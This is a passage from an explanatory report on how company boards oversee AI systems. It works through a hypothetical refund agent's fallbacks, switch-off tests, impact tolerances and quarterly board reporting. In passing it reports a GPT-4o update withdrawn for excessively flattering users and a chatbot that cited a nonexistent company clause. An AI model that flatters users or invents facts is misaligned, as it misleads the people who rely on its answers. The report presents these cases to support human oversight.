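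How the trainees use AI matters as much as how many there are. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment with logic puzzles in which people asked for AI help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked for it did worse once it was gone. The retailer's software could therefore hide the agent's proposal until the trainee has recorded a decision and a reason, then show where the proposal and the decision differ. AI could also play an angry customer and comment on the trainee's replies. Fan describes a trial with 968 people in which practising empathic communication with AI feedback produced a large improvement.

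Practice, tests and junior posts together would cost about £151,000 a year. The agent saves the retailer about £4.4 million a year in wages with 20 clerks still employed, so keeping the skill would use about 3% of the saving. A small company with one specialist would spend a much higher proportion, so it might do better to share trainees with other firms or pay an outside expert to test its system.

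The board should review the list of abilities as the agent improves. Suppose that after three years the agent makes one mistake in 1,000 ordinary claims and practised clerks make five. Most disagreements would then be the clerks' mistakes, so having clerks decide the agent's ordinary claims again would be a poor way to find its errors. The retailer could cut the weekly practice to what it needs to run without the agent, and spend the money saved on the few people who can write difficult test claims and investigate the answers.

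## Could the company carry on without the system?

If the refund agent stopped tomorrow, the retailer's 20 clerks would face 40,000 claims a day. Even at the old pace of two minutes a claim, they could settle only 4,800. Regular practice maintains their skill, but the retailer also needs a fallback, meaning the people, tools and procedures to do the work without the agent. How long the fallback has to last depends on how the retailer lost the agent.

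### Ways to lose a system

Outages are common and usually short. Outage.Report's *Is Claude down?*, a tracker based on users' reports, counted 17 incidents at Claude, Anthropic's AI service, in the 12 months to late August 2026. They lasted 49 minutes on average and 14 hours in total. If the refund agent had depended on Claude, a typical incident would have left about 1,400 claims waiting. Some outages also affect other companies' products. Kanchwala's *Claude Was Down For Thousands, Including Users In India* reports that one on 24 August hit both the chatbot and the interface through which other software uses Claude.

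The connection to a model can be down for much longer than the model itself. In November 2026, Claude's add-in for Excel, Word and PowerPoint was missing for some users for nearly seven days while the core service kept working, according to IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 24 November 2026* (2026). If the refund agent lost its link to the payment system, the retailer would be as badly affected as if the model had failed, even though its supplier had no outage.

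Suppliers also go bankrupt. Character.AI, which runs an AI companion service, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. In December it said that a buyer had won the platform at auction, that the service would keep running, and that users' data would pass to the buyer, except for that of under-18s. Customers of a bankrupt supplier may therefore keep the service but have their records held by a company they did not choose.

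Governments can ban a system. Anthropic's contracts did not allow the Pentagon to use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 the Pentagon gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses", and the company refused. On 6 March the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). That period would have ended on 2 September, but on 11 September the Pentagon was still preparing to finish moving its classified AI work off Anthropic by October, as Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

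Companies could not rely on the courts to settle the matter quickly. In August, a California judge ruled that the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law. That ruling lets the Pentagon bar Claude from work done for it (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*), so a contractor can lose a system because of a dispute between its customer and its supplier.

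Suppliers also retire models. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day, then restored it for paying users after complaints. Finally, a company may withdraw a system it no longer trusts. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the updated model flattered users excessively. It could do so easily because it still had the previous version.

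| How the retailer loses the agent | Notice | Duration | What else it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | None | Minutes to days | Usually nothing |
| Supplier fails or withdraws the product | Days to months | Permanent | Rules and records kept only in the supplier's system |
| Government ban | Perhaps months | Permanent, unless a court overturns it | Other products built on the same model |
| Supplier retires or changes the model | Often months, sometimes none | Permanent | The test results for the old model |
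| Retailer stops an agent it no longer trusts | None | Until it finds and fixes the fault | Confidence in the agent's recent decisions |

An agent the retailer no longer trusts creates the most work, because staff have to re-examine old claims while new ones arrive.

### Impact tolerance

UK financial regulators require firms to set an impact tolerance in advance, which is the most disruption to an important service that the firm can tolerate. Firms measure it in time and, where useful, in other units such as the number of interrupted transactions. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) sets out its expectations for banks and insurers in *Operational resilience impact tolerances for important business services*. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers, has parallel rules in *SYSC 15A Operational resilience*. For the PRA, the limit is the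 point at which more disruption would endanger the firm, an insurer's policyholders or, for some firms, the financial system. The FCA also considers whether more disruption would cause intolerable harm to customers.

An impact tolerance assumes that a disruption has already happened, whereas a risk limit can allow for how likely a loss is. The PRA tells firms to ignore the disruption's cause and probability when they set the tolerance, so directors cannot justify a long tolerance by arguing that long outages are rare. The tolerance applies on ordinary days and at peak times. Firms must be able to stay within it in severe but plausible conditions, and a supplier's failure does not excuse them.

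Under the PRA's rules, a service that keeps running with unreliable data is outside its tolerance, and suspending it may do less harm. The FCA allows a firm to resume a degraded service if doing so would leave customers and markets better off than waiting for a full repair.

The board must approve and regularly review the list of important services, the tolerance for each, and a written assessment of whether the firm can stay within those tolerances. The FCA's *Operational resilience* (2026), a review of how firms are complying, found good progress but said many firms would struggle to stay within tolerance after a severe cyberattack or a major outage at a supplier. It told firms to treat events like the 2025 outages at Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Cloudflare as plausible.

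These rules do not bind the retailer, but its board could adopt a tolerance in the same form: no customer waits more than three days for a refund decision, even if the agent is unavailable for five. Messages about fire or injury must reach product-safety staff within an hour, whether or not the agent is working.

### Leaving a supplier

The EU's DORA rules deal with permanent losses as well as temporary ones. The EU's *Article 28 General principles* (2022) requires financial firms to have an exit strategy for any outside technology service that supports a critical or important function. The strategy must allow for the supplier failing, the service getting worse and the contract ending. A firm has to be able to leave without disrupting its business, breaking its regulatory obligations or giving clients a worse service. To do that, it must:

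- identify alternatives, either another supplier or its own staff and systems;
- plan how to remove its data from the supplier and transfer them securely and completely;
- document the exit plan, test it sufficiently and review it periodically;
- have contingency measures that keep the business running in the meantime.

Contracts must let the firm terminate for reasons including a serious breach, a material change in the supplier's situation, and evidence that the supplier manages technology risk badly. DORA's introductory text also suggests mandatory transition periods, in which the supplier keeps providing the service while the firm moves off it.

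The EU's *Article 5 Governance and organisation* (2022) requires directors to approve the firm's continuity and supplier policies and its plans for responding to and recovering from technology failures. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1773* (2024), the supplier policy must cover exits and take into account how heavily the firm depends on a few suppliers and how easily it could transfer the service. The board must review the policy at least once a year. Before signing a contract, the firm must consider whether the supplier's location exposes it to embargoes or sanctions. Neither Article 5 nor Article 28 requires the board to approve each exit plan separately, but directors should at least see the plans for systems the company could not do without.

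The retailer could put much of this into its contract. The supplier would have to return the refund rules and claim records in a format that other systems can read, and keep the agent running for 60 days after either side ends the contract. The retailer should also keep its own copy of the 200 difficult test claims it wrote for the agent, so that it can test a replacement within days. But the retailer cannot rely on the contract alone, because a bankrupt supplier may be unable to keep the agent running for those 60 days, and a government ban may forbid it.

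### The retailer's backlog

Suppose the retailer has 80 people who can settle refunds, including the 20 specialists and 60 former clerks who now do other customer-service work. During an outage they lose the agent's summaries and have to find each order and write each reply themselves, so they each settle ten claims an hour instead of 30. In eight hours they settle 6,400 claims, or 16% of the 40,000 that arrive each day.

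The other 33,600 claims a day go unprocessed, so after five days 168,000 claims worth about £10 million are waiting. If the restored agent can process 60,000 claims a day, it can handle the 40,000 new ones and 20,000 old ones, so clearing the backlog takes another 8.4 days. A five-day outage therefore disrupts refunds for more than 13 days. The agent can't go much faster unless someone raises its limit of £150,000 an hour, because 60,000 claims a day at £60 each come to exactly that.

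No single customer waits 13 days, however, if staff and the agent take claims in order of arrival. By the end of the fifth day, the clerks have settled 32,000 claims, which is what arrived in the first 0.8 days. The customer next in line has waited 4.2 days, and after that the waits get shorter. In general, if an outage lasts L days and the fallback handles a share s of the claims, the longest wait is

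(1 − s)L.

To keep the longest wait within T days during an outage of L days, the share of claims the fallback handles, s, must be at least 1 − T/L. If the outage lasts five days and the company can tolerate a three-day wait, the fallback has to handle at least 40% of claims.

| Plan | Why it is enough | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Keep 200 clerks instead of 80 | They settle 16,000 claims a day, or 40% | £3.6 million a year in extra wages |
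| Keep 80 clerks, and pay 60% of claims automatically under a simple rule | They settle 6,400 of the other 16,000, or 40% | The rule pays more dishonest customers |
| Double the clerks' speed with better search screens and prepared replies, and pay 20% of claims automatically | They settle 12,800 of the other 32,000, or 40% | Staff have to maintain tools they rarely use |
| Keep 80 clerks, and start a replacement agent within three and a half days | The longest wait is 2.9 days | The replacement has to be ready before the outage |

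The tolerance has to hold for every customer, so an average can mislead directors. If the simple rule paid only 30% of claims, it and the clerks would together handle 46%. That total looks like enough, but customers whose claims the rule did not cover would wait up to 3.9 days.

An outage would be harder to handle in January. If claims double to 80,000 a day, the 80 clerks can settle only 8% of them, and even after the agent returns, it can settle only 60,000 a day. The retailer would need either a faster agent and a higher payment limit for that month, or a plan to pay more claims automatically.

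The clerks also cannot keep the company running if the system is lost permanently. After 30 days, about a million claims would be waiting. The clerks can give the retailer a few days to start using an alternative, so the choice of alternative matters.

### Choosing a fallback

The annual costs in this table are invented, but their relative size is plausible.

| Fallback | Annual cost of keeping it ready | Where it helps most | Where it fails |
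|---|---|---|---|
| Second supplier's agent | £150,000 | The first supplier fails, or its product gets worse | Both agents depend on the same model or cloud service |
| Open-weight model run in-house | £300,000 | A supplier withdraws or changes its model | The retailer has no engineers who can run it |
| Rule-based system | £60,000 | The first days of any loss | Complicated claims, and fraudsters who work out the rule |
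| 120 extra clerks | £3.6 million | Claims that need judgment | A busy month, or staff who have lost the skill |
| Reduced service | Almost nothing | Work that can safely wait | Customers who need the money now |

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so a company can download the model and run it on computers it controls. Nobody can remotely switch off or alter the retailer's copy. KPMG and INSEAD want boards to oversee the wider balance between technology sovereignty, meaning control over one's own technology, and the speed and scale that an outside supplier offers. The retailer would have to test the model on its own claims, secure it, and pay someone to keep it working, which is a lot of work and expense for a system it may never use. A company with several important AI systems could spread that expense across them.

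A rule-based system follows conditions that a programmer has written, such as "pay if the claim is under £50 and the customer has had fewer than three refunds this year". It will make some poor decisions, but staff can read the rule and predict what it will do. It also doesn't need an AI supplier. The retailer should keep the exact conditions secret and cap the total the rule can pay each day.

Reducing the service is often the cheapest option. The retailer could tell customers to expect an answer in three days, stop refunding items it normally lets people keep, and let anyone with an urgent problem phone a clerk. It should write the message to customers in advance. The FCA expects firms to plan how they would quickly warn customers during a disruption, including those they can't normally contact directly.

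This retailer would probably do best to use the rule and the 80 clerks for the first few days, and a second supplier for anything longer. Keeping the rule and the second supplier ready would cost £210,000 a year, or about 5% of the £4.4 million the agent saves in wages.

### Why two suppliers can fail together

For a company with two suppliers, whether they share causes of failure matters far more than how reliable each one is. Suppose each is unavailable for 14 hours a year, as Claude was by Outage.Report's count. If their failures were independent, both would be down together for about 80 seconds a year. But if a tenth of the first supplier's downtime came from a cloud service that both use, they would be down together for about 84 minutes, roughly 60 times as long.

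The most obvious overlap is the model. Two companies may sell competing refund agents that both run on Claude, in which case an Anthropic outage or a ban on Claude would stop both. The agents may also share a cloud provider or the network service that routes their traffic. Both need the retailer's own order database and payment system, so a fault in either would stop refunds even if both agents were working.

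If the first supplier fails and its thousand retail customers all switch to the second in the same hour, the second may run out of computing power and fail too. The retailer should therefore pay for guaranteed capacity, because an unused account gives it no priority.

UK rules require financial firms to map the people, processes, technology, facilities and information behind each important service, including what their suppliers rely on, to find shared dependencies. The retailer's map could be a single page that lists, for each supplier, the model, the cloud provider and region, the payment connection and the country whose laws apply. If any name appears twice, the retailer needs another fallback for it, which is one reason to keep the rule-based system on the retailer's own computers.

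### How Norsk Hydro ran by hand

Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer with about 35,000 employees, lost most of its computer systems on 19 March 2019. Attackers had encrypted its files and demanded a ransom. The company refused to pay and spent weeks restoring its systems from backups. In June, the BBC reported that the attack had affected 22,000 computers at 170 sites and cost about £45 million.

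Much of Hydro kept producing metal. Smelters carried on with more manual work than usual, and staff elsewhere used pen and paper. Some retired workers came back to help run production lines the old way. But the division that shapes aluminium into components ran at roughly half its normal output in the first days, and the division's building-products business almost stopped. Hydro posted updates on Facebook while its website was down.

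This was possible partly because workers could operate much of the machinery without the office network, and enough people remembered how. The company also had usable backups, so it did not depend on the attackers to recover its data. It accepted lower output at some plants and did not try to restore everything at once.

The retailer has fewer of these advantages. Its clerks have no machinery to operate by hand when they handle refunds, because the orders and payments exist only as data. Without that data, a clerk can't tell whether a customer bought the item. The retailer therefore needs a copy of recent orders that clerks can search without the agent, and a way to make payments without going through the supplier. It also can't rely indefinitely on retired clerks who learned the work before the agent was introduced.

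### Switching the agent off on purpose

A written plan for working without the system may depend on a password that has expired or a clerk who has left. The surest way to find out whether the plan works is to switch the system off. In 2014 Facebook took a whole data-centre region offline to see whether its other data centres could handle the load.

Tests can be discussions on paper, simulations or trials on live systems, and the PRA warns that a test should not itself create a material risk of disruption. The retailer could build up gradually, starting with a morning in which managers talk through a supplier's bankruptcy. A month later, they could divert a random tenth of claims to 50 clerks for a day, with the agent available in case something goes wrong. Then they could stop the agent completely for eight hours on an ordinary Tuesday, without telling the clerks the date, and start the rule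 that pays 60% of claims.

The board should agree in advance what counts as passing.

| Test | Pass |
|---|---|
| Stop the agent | The person on duty stops it within 15 minutes, without the supplier's help |
| Start the fallback | Clerks can search orders and make payments within an hour |
| Speed | Clerks take no more than six minutes a claim on average |
| Quality | Reviewers find no more errors in 500 of the clerks' decisions than the clerks usually make |
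| Safety | All 20 planted messages about fire or injury reach product-safety staff within an hour |
| Restart | The agent loses no claims and pays none twice |

Clerks fail the drill if they can keep up only by skipping checks, even if the queue is empty. A team also fails if it relied on summaries the agent wrote that morning, because it would have no new summaries on the second day of a real outage.

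An eight-hour test also makes the fallback look better than it is. About 13,300 claims arrive in eight hours. The rule pays 60% of them, and the clerks can easily settle the other 5,300. Over a full day, the clerks can settle only 40% of what the rule leaves, because claims keep arriving overnight when they aren't working. The retailer should use the clerks' measured speed to calculate what would happen over five days, and run at least one test overnight. It should also test the second supplier with real claims, since a contract does not prove that the other agent works.

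A failed test is useful if the company fixes what went wrong and repeats the test. The FCA requires firms to look for lessons after each test or real disruption, correct the weaknesses they find, and then test again. Directors should see the results, including the failures. NACD's survey of its members found a gap between how boards discuss risk and the information they need about whether their companies could withstand disruption.

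### When full recovery is not worth the price

Keeping 120 extra clerks would cost £3.6 million a year. In a five-day outage, they would reduce the final backlog from 168,000 claims to 120,000. If each waiting claim costs the retailer £10 in complaints and lost business, the clerks would save £480,000. They would pay for themselves only if the agent had more than seven such outages a year.

The rule-based system is a much better buy. In a five-day outage, it would cut the number of waiting claims by 120,000, which is worth £1.2 million. If 5% of the claims it paid were invalid, at an average of £30 each, the retailer would lose £180,000, leaving a net saving of about £1 million. That justifies spending £60,000 a year on the system if such outages happen more than once every 17 years. Nobody knows how often they will happen, but directors can judge whether to expect more than one in 17 years.

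The tolerance is the amount of disruption that would do unacceptable harm, regardless of how likely it is. The directors should consider probability when deciding how much to spend on prevention, and they can decide that preventing every possible breach would cost too much. The calculation should include customers' losses as well as the retailer's. A four-day delay may cost the company £10 but could leave a customer unable to pay a bill, which is a good reason to keep an urgent phone line open even if it never pays for itself.

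Some systems need no fallback. If the retailer uses AI to write product descriptions and it stops, the retailer can keep last week's descriptions for a month. But it should keep people ready to read messages about fires and injuries regardless of the numbers, and it should never plan to miss a legal deadline for paying refunds. It can afford both because they need only a few staff or a small share of the claims.

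The retailer's board might then record that it accepts the following:

- If both suppliers fail for five days in January, many customers will wait more than three days.
- The rule will pay some dishonest customers during an outage, up to a daily cap.
- The company will not employ 120 more clerks to prevent either of these.

The PRA expects the boards of regulated firms to judge whether exceeding a tolerance in a particular scenario is acceptable, and to be able to explain why. The retailer's directors should also write down what would make them reconsider, such as the number of trained people falling below 80, a failed switch-off test, or both suppliers moving to the same model. Then, if executives cut the 60 former clerks next year to save money, the board will know it has to decide again.

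## What do boards know about their companies' AI, and what should they be told?

The retailer's directors agreed to reconsider their plans if the number of trained people fell below 80. They can do that only if somebody tells them when it happens. Surveys suggest that most boards now discuss AI but few receive regular figures about it.

### What the surveys find

In NACD's *2025 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* (2025), more than 62% of directors reported setting aside time for the full board to discuss AI. NACD's *Economic Uncertainty and Cyber Risks Top Board Priorities* (2025) reports that the share of boards that routinely discuss AI had more than doubled since 2023, but that few had built AI into their governance structures, strategy or risk monitoring. The answers came from just over 200 directors, all NACD members, who are probably more diligent than average. According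 to McKinsey, about 15% of boards receive AI-related metrics of any kind.

The consulting firm Protiviti and BoardProspects, a recruitment service for directors, surveyed 772 directors and executives worldwide in late 2025. Protiviti's *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting* (2026) reports that 63% of organisations with high returns on AI discuss it at every board meeting, compared with 13% of those with low returns. Protiviti concludes that regular oversight distinguishes the organisations with high returns. But respondents rated their own returns, and a board has more to discuss when its company's heavy investment in AI is paying off.

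In Europe and the Middle East, 80% of executives said an AI incident had reached their board or senior management in the past year, according to IBM's *Eight in Ten EMEA Enterprises Escalate AI Incidents to Board or C-Suite* (2026). *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that 40% of the affected organisations changed their AI policy or framework in response. The polling firm Censuswide questioned 3,221 executives for IBM in September 2026, all at employers with at least 1,000 staff. The 80% could mean that AI systems often fail or that staff are good at reporting failures, and it includes incidents that reached senior management but not the board.

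Companies usually assign responsibility for AI risk formally, but it is less clear who is accountable in practice. Gibson (2026), in *AI agents are testing corporate governance*, reports from the same survey that 98% of executives said their organisation had formally assigned AI risk at board level. When asked who answers for harm caused by an AI agent, only 17% chose the chief information or technology officer, the most common answer. Just 37% had a board-reviewed estimate of what gaps in their AI governance could cost.

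NACD, Protiviti, McKinsey and IBM choose the questions in their surveys, and all four sell services or products to companies that worry about AI. Surveys like these can measure how often AI is on board agendas, but they count a five-minute update the same as an hour's debate. Anyone who wanted to find out what a board knows would have to ask its directors which of the company's AI systems can spend money without approval, and compare their answers with the company's records.

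### Do boards that understand AI do better?

In the MIT study that McKinsey cites, companies with savvy boards had a return on equity 10.9 percentage points above their industry's average. Return on equity is a year's profit as a percentage of the shareholders' stake, as recorded in the company's accounts.

Woerner's *Digitally Savvy Boards* describes how researchers used software to search the biographies of 28,779 directors at 2,788 US-listed companies with revenues above $1 billion. The software looked for 162 keywords, built from terms such as "AI" and "privacy technology". The researchers counted a board as savvy if at least three of its directors qualified, and 26% of boards met that threshold.

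The other 74% of companies averaged 3.8 points below their industry, but this is not separate evidence. If 26% of companies average 10.9 points above their industry, the rest must average about 3.8 points below it for the two groups to balance out.

The result also depends on the choice of keywords. With a list from 2019, 72% of boards counted as savvy in 2024, and the researchers found no statistically significant link with financial performance. The link reappeared when they wrote a new list. Woerner attributes this to the older skills having become too common to set a company apart, which is plausible. But large, profitable companies often adopt new technology early, so a list of new technologies may identify these companies regardless of what their directors do. The companies with savvy boards were indeed larger, with market values averaging $15.5 billion above their industry's average.

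*AI-Savvy Boards Drive Superior Performance*, by Weill, Woerner and Banner, makes a causal claim in its title that a correlation cannot support. Successful companies may find it easier to recruit directors with AI experience, and may also mention AI more often in directors' biographies. A stronger study would compare the later results of companies that lost a director with AI experience for an unrelated reason, such as illness, with those of similar companies that kept theirs.

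The retailer still has a good reason to recruit directors who understand AI, because someone on the board has to be able to recognise an evasive answer, but it should not expect them to raise its return on equity by ten percentage points.

### One page a quarter

Boards can receive too much information as well as too little. In a March 2026 judgment on the casino company Star Entertainment, Justice Michael Lee of Australia's Federal Court described its board papers as "Brobdingnagian electronic document dumps", according to Shadow AI Watch. The law firm Corrs reports that Lee expected boards to "control the information they receive". The retailer's board should therefore decide what its AI report contains and not leave this to management.

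A single page is enough for the essentials, with the details available behind it.

| Heading | What the retailer's page might say |
|---|---|
| Systems and owners | Nine AI systems, two of them new. The refund agent (owner: head of customer service) and two others run on the same supplier's model. |
| Limits and breaches | Refund errors: 0.46% of 20,000 checked decisions, up from 0.41%. Limit: 0.5%. The true rate is probably between 0.37% and 0.56%. Eleven wrongly refused refunds are still unpaid after 14 days, and each is a breach. |
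| Incidents and near misses | An update made 5% of decisions wrong for seven hours and cost £35,000. An engineer found a password that would have let the agent delete order records. Nobody had used it. |
| Changes in delegation | The agent now settles a tenth of claims between £500 and £1,000, as the board agreed in March. Its temporary access to loyalty points has ended. |
| Results of tests | Staff stopped the agent in 11 minutes (pass: 15). Clerks took seven minutes a claim without it (pass: six), so they failed. They will repeat the test on 14 July. |
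| What management does not know | Whether the agent wrongly refuses more customers who write in poor English. Reviewers will report in September. How many staff use AI tools the company has not approved. The head of IT will report in July. |

The error rate is within its limit, but it is rising and may already be too high, so directors should ask about it now. The failed test matters even though it ran over by only one minute. Even with the simple rule paying 60% of claims, some customers would wait 3.3 days in a five-day outage, longer than the board's three-day limit.

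The last row is the easiest to leave blank. IBM (2026) surveyed 2,000 senior technology executives, and two-thirds said they were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. A blank row is therefore more likely to mean that nobody looked than that management knows everything. Each entry needs someone to answer it and a date for the answer.

The finance team should compile the page, because the head of customer service has a reason to make the refund agent look good. The format should stay the same each quarter, and the page should state any change in how the company counts errors. McKinsey suggests that boards also see the percentage of processes that use AI. The retailer should leave this percentage off the page, because it rises whenever more processes use AI, whether or not the AI helps.

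Law360 recommends that management group the company's AI systems by purpose, separating those used for internal efficiency from those that inform regulated decisions, deal with customers or affect safety. It also warns that shareholders preparing a lawsuit look first at how management described the company's AI to the board. If an AI agent that handles refunds is still being tested, for example, management should tell the board.

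### What cannot wait for the next meeting

McKinsey wants a company's AI policy to state which incidents reach the board and how quickly. The retailer might adopt these rules:

| Event | Who must hear, and when |
|---|---|
| Losses from one cause pass £500,000 | The chair, the same day |
| The agent closes a report of fire or injury | The chair, the same day, and all directors within two days |
| Staff find that the company is keeping refunds the law requires it to pay | The chair of the audit committee, within a day |
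| The agent exceeds its authority, or someone widens it without approval | The chair of the audit committee, within two days |
| Customers are likely to wait more than three days | The chair, the same day |
| A regulator opens an inquiry into one of the AI systems | All directors, within two days |

The first rule counts the total loss from one cause because slow failures are easy to miss. If the agent starts overpaying by £24,000 a day just after a quarterly meeting, the company will have lost £2.2 million by the next one, although no single day's loss looks alarming. Under the rule, the chair should hear about it after 21 days.

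The person whose system failed should not be the only one who can report the failure. The head of customer service, for example, may sincerely believe the problem will be fixed by Friday and so not report it. The reviewers and the chief risk officer therefore need the right to contact the chair directly.

Directors would learn to ignore alerts if they received too many. Once a year, the board could review every alert and raise the threshold for any kind that never led a director to ask a question or change a decision. It should not change the alert rules for injuries and unlawful conduct, however rarely they apply.

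### Why one channel is not enough

Star Entertainment's board depended on a few executives to pass on bad news. ASIC, the Australian companies regulator, sued directors and executives over how they handled the risks of money laundering and other crime at the company's casinos. ASIC's *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties* reports that the court found against the former chief executive, Matthias Bekier, and the former chief legal and risk officer, Paula Martin, and dismissed the case against seven non-executive directors, who sat on the board but did not run the company.

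The non-executives were entitled to rely on Bekier and Martin to report serious risks, but neither did, according to Clayton Utz's *What directors and officers need to know about ASIC's Court result*. Some information about the risks was in the board papers, though sometimes in an appendix or in a chief executive's report that understated it. Martin was also the company secretary (Clayton Utz, *The role of AI in corporate governance*), so one person held the senior legal, risk and secretarial posts. The non-executives won, but the law firm Johnson Winter Slattery (2026) quotes Lee's remark that the evidence did not show a board "actively pressing management with difficult questions".

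The retailer's board needs several sources that do not all pass through the chief executive:

- Internal audit, the employees who check the company's own controls, reports to the audit committee. Each quarter, the committee's chair could pick one figure from the page and have the auditors recalculate it from the original records.
- Outside assessors can test what employees lack the skill or independence to test. The audit committee should hire them and receive their report before management can edit it.
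- Staff who raise concerns often notice problems first. A clerk might see that the agent keeps refusing customers of one courier. Clerks need a way to reach the audit committee without going through their manager, and protection from retaliation.
- The chief risk officer should meet the non-executives at every board meeting without other executives in the room. If the meeting is routine, asking for it does not look like an accusation. A useful question is what the risk officer would have added to the page.

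Internal audits seem to find AI errors. *84% of execs trust AI is accurate* (Gaetano, 2026) reports that 26% of executives said internal audits had detected AI errors that had already reached the board or people outside the company. Independent checks on suppliers are rarer. In IBM's survey, only 13% of executives said their organisation required independent assurance or certification of other companies' AI, while 54% acknowledged gaps in how they governed it.

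Executives may object that directors who talk to clerks and auditors will start running the company. Directors can avoid this by using these conversations to gather information and giving their instructions through the chief executive. If a clerk's complaint turns out to be right, the board should ask the chief executive how and by when the problem will be fixed.

### Committee or full board

A director who chairs a busy audit committee may have little time for AI. Even a full board that sets aside half an hour for AI at each of four meetings a year discusses it for only two hours in total.

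| Who oversees AI | Main advantage | Main drawback | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dedicated AI committee | Time to study the subject | Other directors may stop paying attention | AI is the company's main product, or could cause serious physical harm |
| An existing audit or risk committee | Already examines controls and meets the auditors | May treat AI only as a risk, or run out of time | AI supports an ordinary business |
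| The full board | Every director hears the same evidence | Little time for detail | Small companies, and decisions that commit the whole company |

In IBM's survey, 26% of executives reported a dedicated AI committee at board level. Technology committees, which have a wider remit, existed at 15% of S&P 500 companies in 2024, according to Woerner. One director told the researchers that about 20% of the full board's time on technology went to strategy before the company had such a committee, and that afterwards the board spent 40% of its time on technology strategy. Almost all the directors interviewed favoured these committees, but there were only twelve interviews.

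Even with a committee, knowledge may not spread across the board. Another chair recalled that two directors who understood digital technology "talked mostly to each other", and that the subject became part of every board conversation only when there were three such directors.

In a survey reported in Corporate Board Member's *As Board AI Use Rises, Rules And Oversight Remain Scarce*, 63% of directors on risk committees expected AI to have one of its greatest effects on discussions of risk and compliance, compared with 31% of other directors. The article cautions that companies with risk committees may simply be larger or more heavily regulated.

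McKinsey suggests sending large investments to the full board, and risk frameworks and important suppliers to committees. Routine operating decisions would go to neither. The retailer could do much the same. Its full board would approve the risk appetite and the agent's authority, and discuss the quarterly page. Its audit committee would check the figures, hire the assessors and hear staff concerns. A separate AI committee would make sense if the retailer began selling its refund agent to other shops.

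### Relying on a report that AI drafted

Directors cannot verify every figure themselves, so company law lets them rely on others. Peregrine and Sorensen, writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog in October 2026, trace this right to the board's power to delegate daily operations to management. In Delaware, directors may rely on officers, employees, board committees and outside experts whom they reasonably believe to be reliable and competent.

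An AI system is not among those on whom directors may rely by statute. An article on Mondaq argues that AI is not a "person" who can exercise professional judgment or take legal responsibility, so directors must rely on the people who use it and check its work. JD Supra points out that California's statute raises the same difficulty because it also lists the people on whom directors may rely.

On this reasoning, using AI to draft a report does not by itself remove the protection. If the retailer's finance director has AI write the quarterly page, checks it against the records and presents it as her own work, the board is relying on her. If software sends the page straight to the directors and no officer answers for it, they have nobody to rely on. The case is harder if the finance director signs the page without reading it. Directors who reasonably trusted her would probably still be protected,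 but not if they knew she never checked such reports, or if the page contradicted itself.

The board can better protect itself by requiring each report to include a short note that names the officer responsible, identifies the figures that AI calculated or summarised, and explains how someone checked them.

### Directors who use AI themselves

Boards get nearly all of their information from the managers they oversee. *Using AI in the Boardroom*, written for the accounting firm PwC by DeNicola, Berlin and Smilowitz, suggests that AI could reduce this dependence. Directors could use it to compare the company with its competitors through their public reports, or to analyse years of board papers. At the retailer, a director might ask AI to compare the last eight quarterly pages. The comparison could show that the definition of an error changed in March, or that a promised repair disappeared from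 the page without anyone reporting it finished.

Using AI to review board papers helps most when the papers already contain the evidence. AI cannot find customers who were wrongly refused if management never counted them, so directors still need auditors to examine management's claims.

Directors also use AI to challenge their own thinking. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) describes a director who asks AI to argue against every proposed acquisition. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund gave an AI system a seat and a vote on its board, although the country's financial regulator says the appointment breaks national law.

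Estimates of how many directors use AI vary widely. In a survey by OnBoard (2026), which sells software to boards, 92% of directors used it for board work. PwC's 2025 survey of directors found that 35% of boards had incorporated AI into their oversight. Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026), conducted with the Society for Corporate Governance in March and April, surveyed mainly company secretaries and lawyers at 92 public and 14 private companies. Of the respondents at public companies, 71% did not know whether directors had used AI to prepare for or hold meetings in the past six months. The results may be compatible, since company secretaries often don't know what directors do on their own devices.

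In the Star case, Justice Lee saw nothing wrong with using AI to understand board papers, but he objected to a "quiet normalisation of private reliance" on computer-generated summaries without an agreed policy (Neely, 2026, *AI in the boardroom*). In Deloitte's survey, 51% of public companies had no rules on directors' use of AI, and only 8% expected anyone to review its output or check it for accuracy.

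A summary of board papers can easily omit the one paragraph that matters. Star's warnings were sometimes in appendices, which a summary may shorten most. If all ten of the retailer's directors use the same summarizing tool, they may all miss the same warning. They would probably notice different things if they read the papers themselves.

AI can also invent information. Neely describes another Australian case, in which two directors of a private company asked ChatGPT how to remove a third. ChatGPT cited a nonexistent clause in the company's constitution, and the court found that the two directors had treated him oppressively. Neely acknowledges that two cases are limited evidence, and neither made a board liable for using a summary.

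Avoiding AI altogether carries risks too. *AI in the Boardroom* (2026), by the Canadian law firm Fasken, says that directors who rely on AI too little could plausibly face legal risks similar to those who rely on it too much. In *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance*, Jørgensen (2026) expects AI to lead people to demand more diligence from directors, although she works for a company that sells AI software to boards.

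The law firm Goodwin (2026) recommends that boards apply the same controls to their own AI that they expect of management. For the retailer's board, this could mean four rules:

- Directors use only a tool the company has approved, so that confidential papers do not end up in a public chatbot.
- They read the quarterly page themselves and use AI only for the longer papers behind it.
- Before using a new tool, they give it old board papers that contained a serious warning and see whether it finds the warning.
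- If the AI's figures differ from management's, they check the source and ask a named executive to explain the difference before the meeting.

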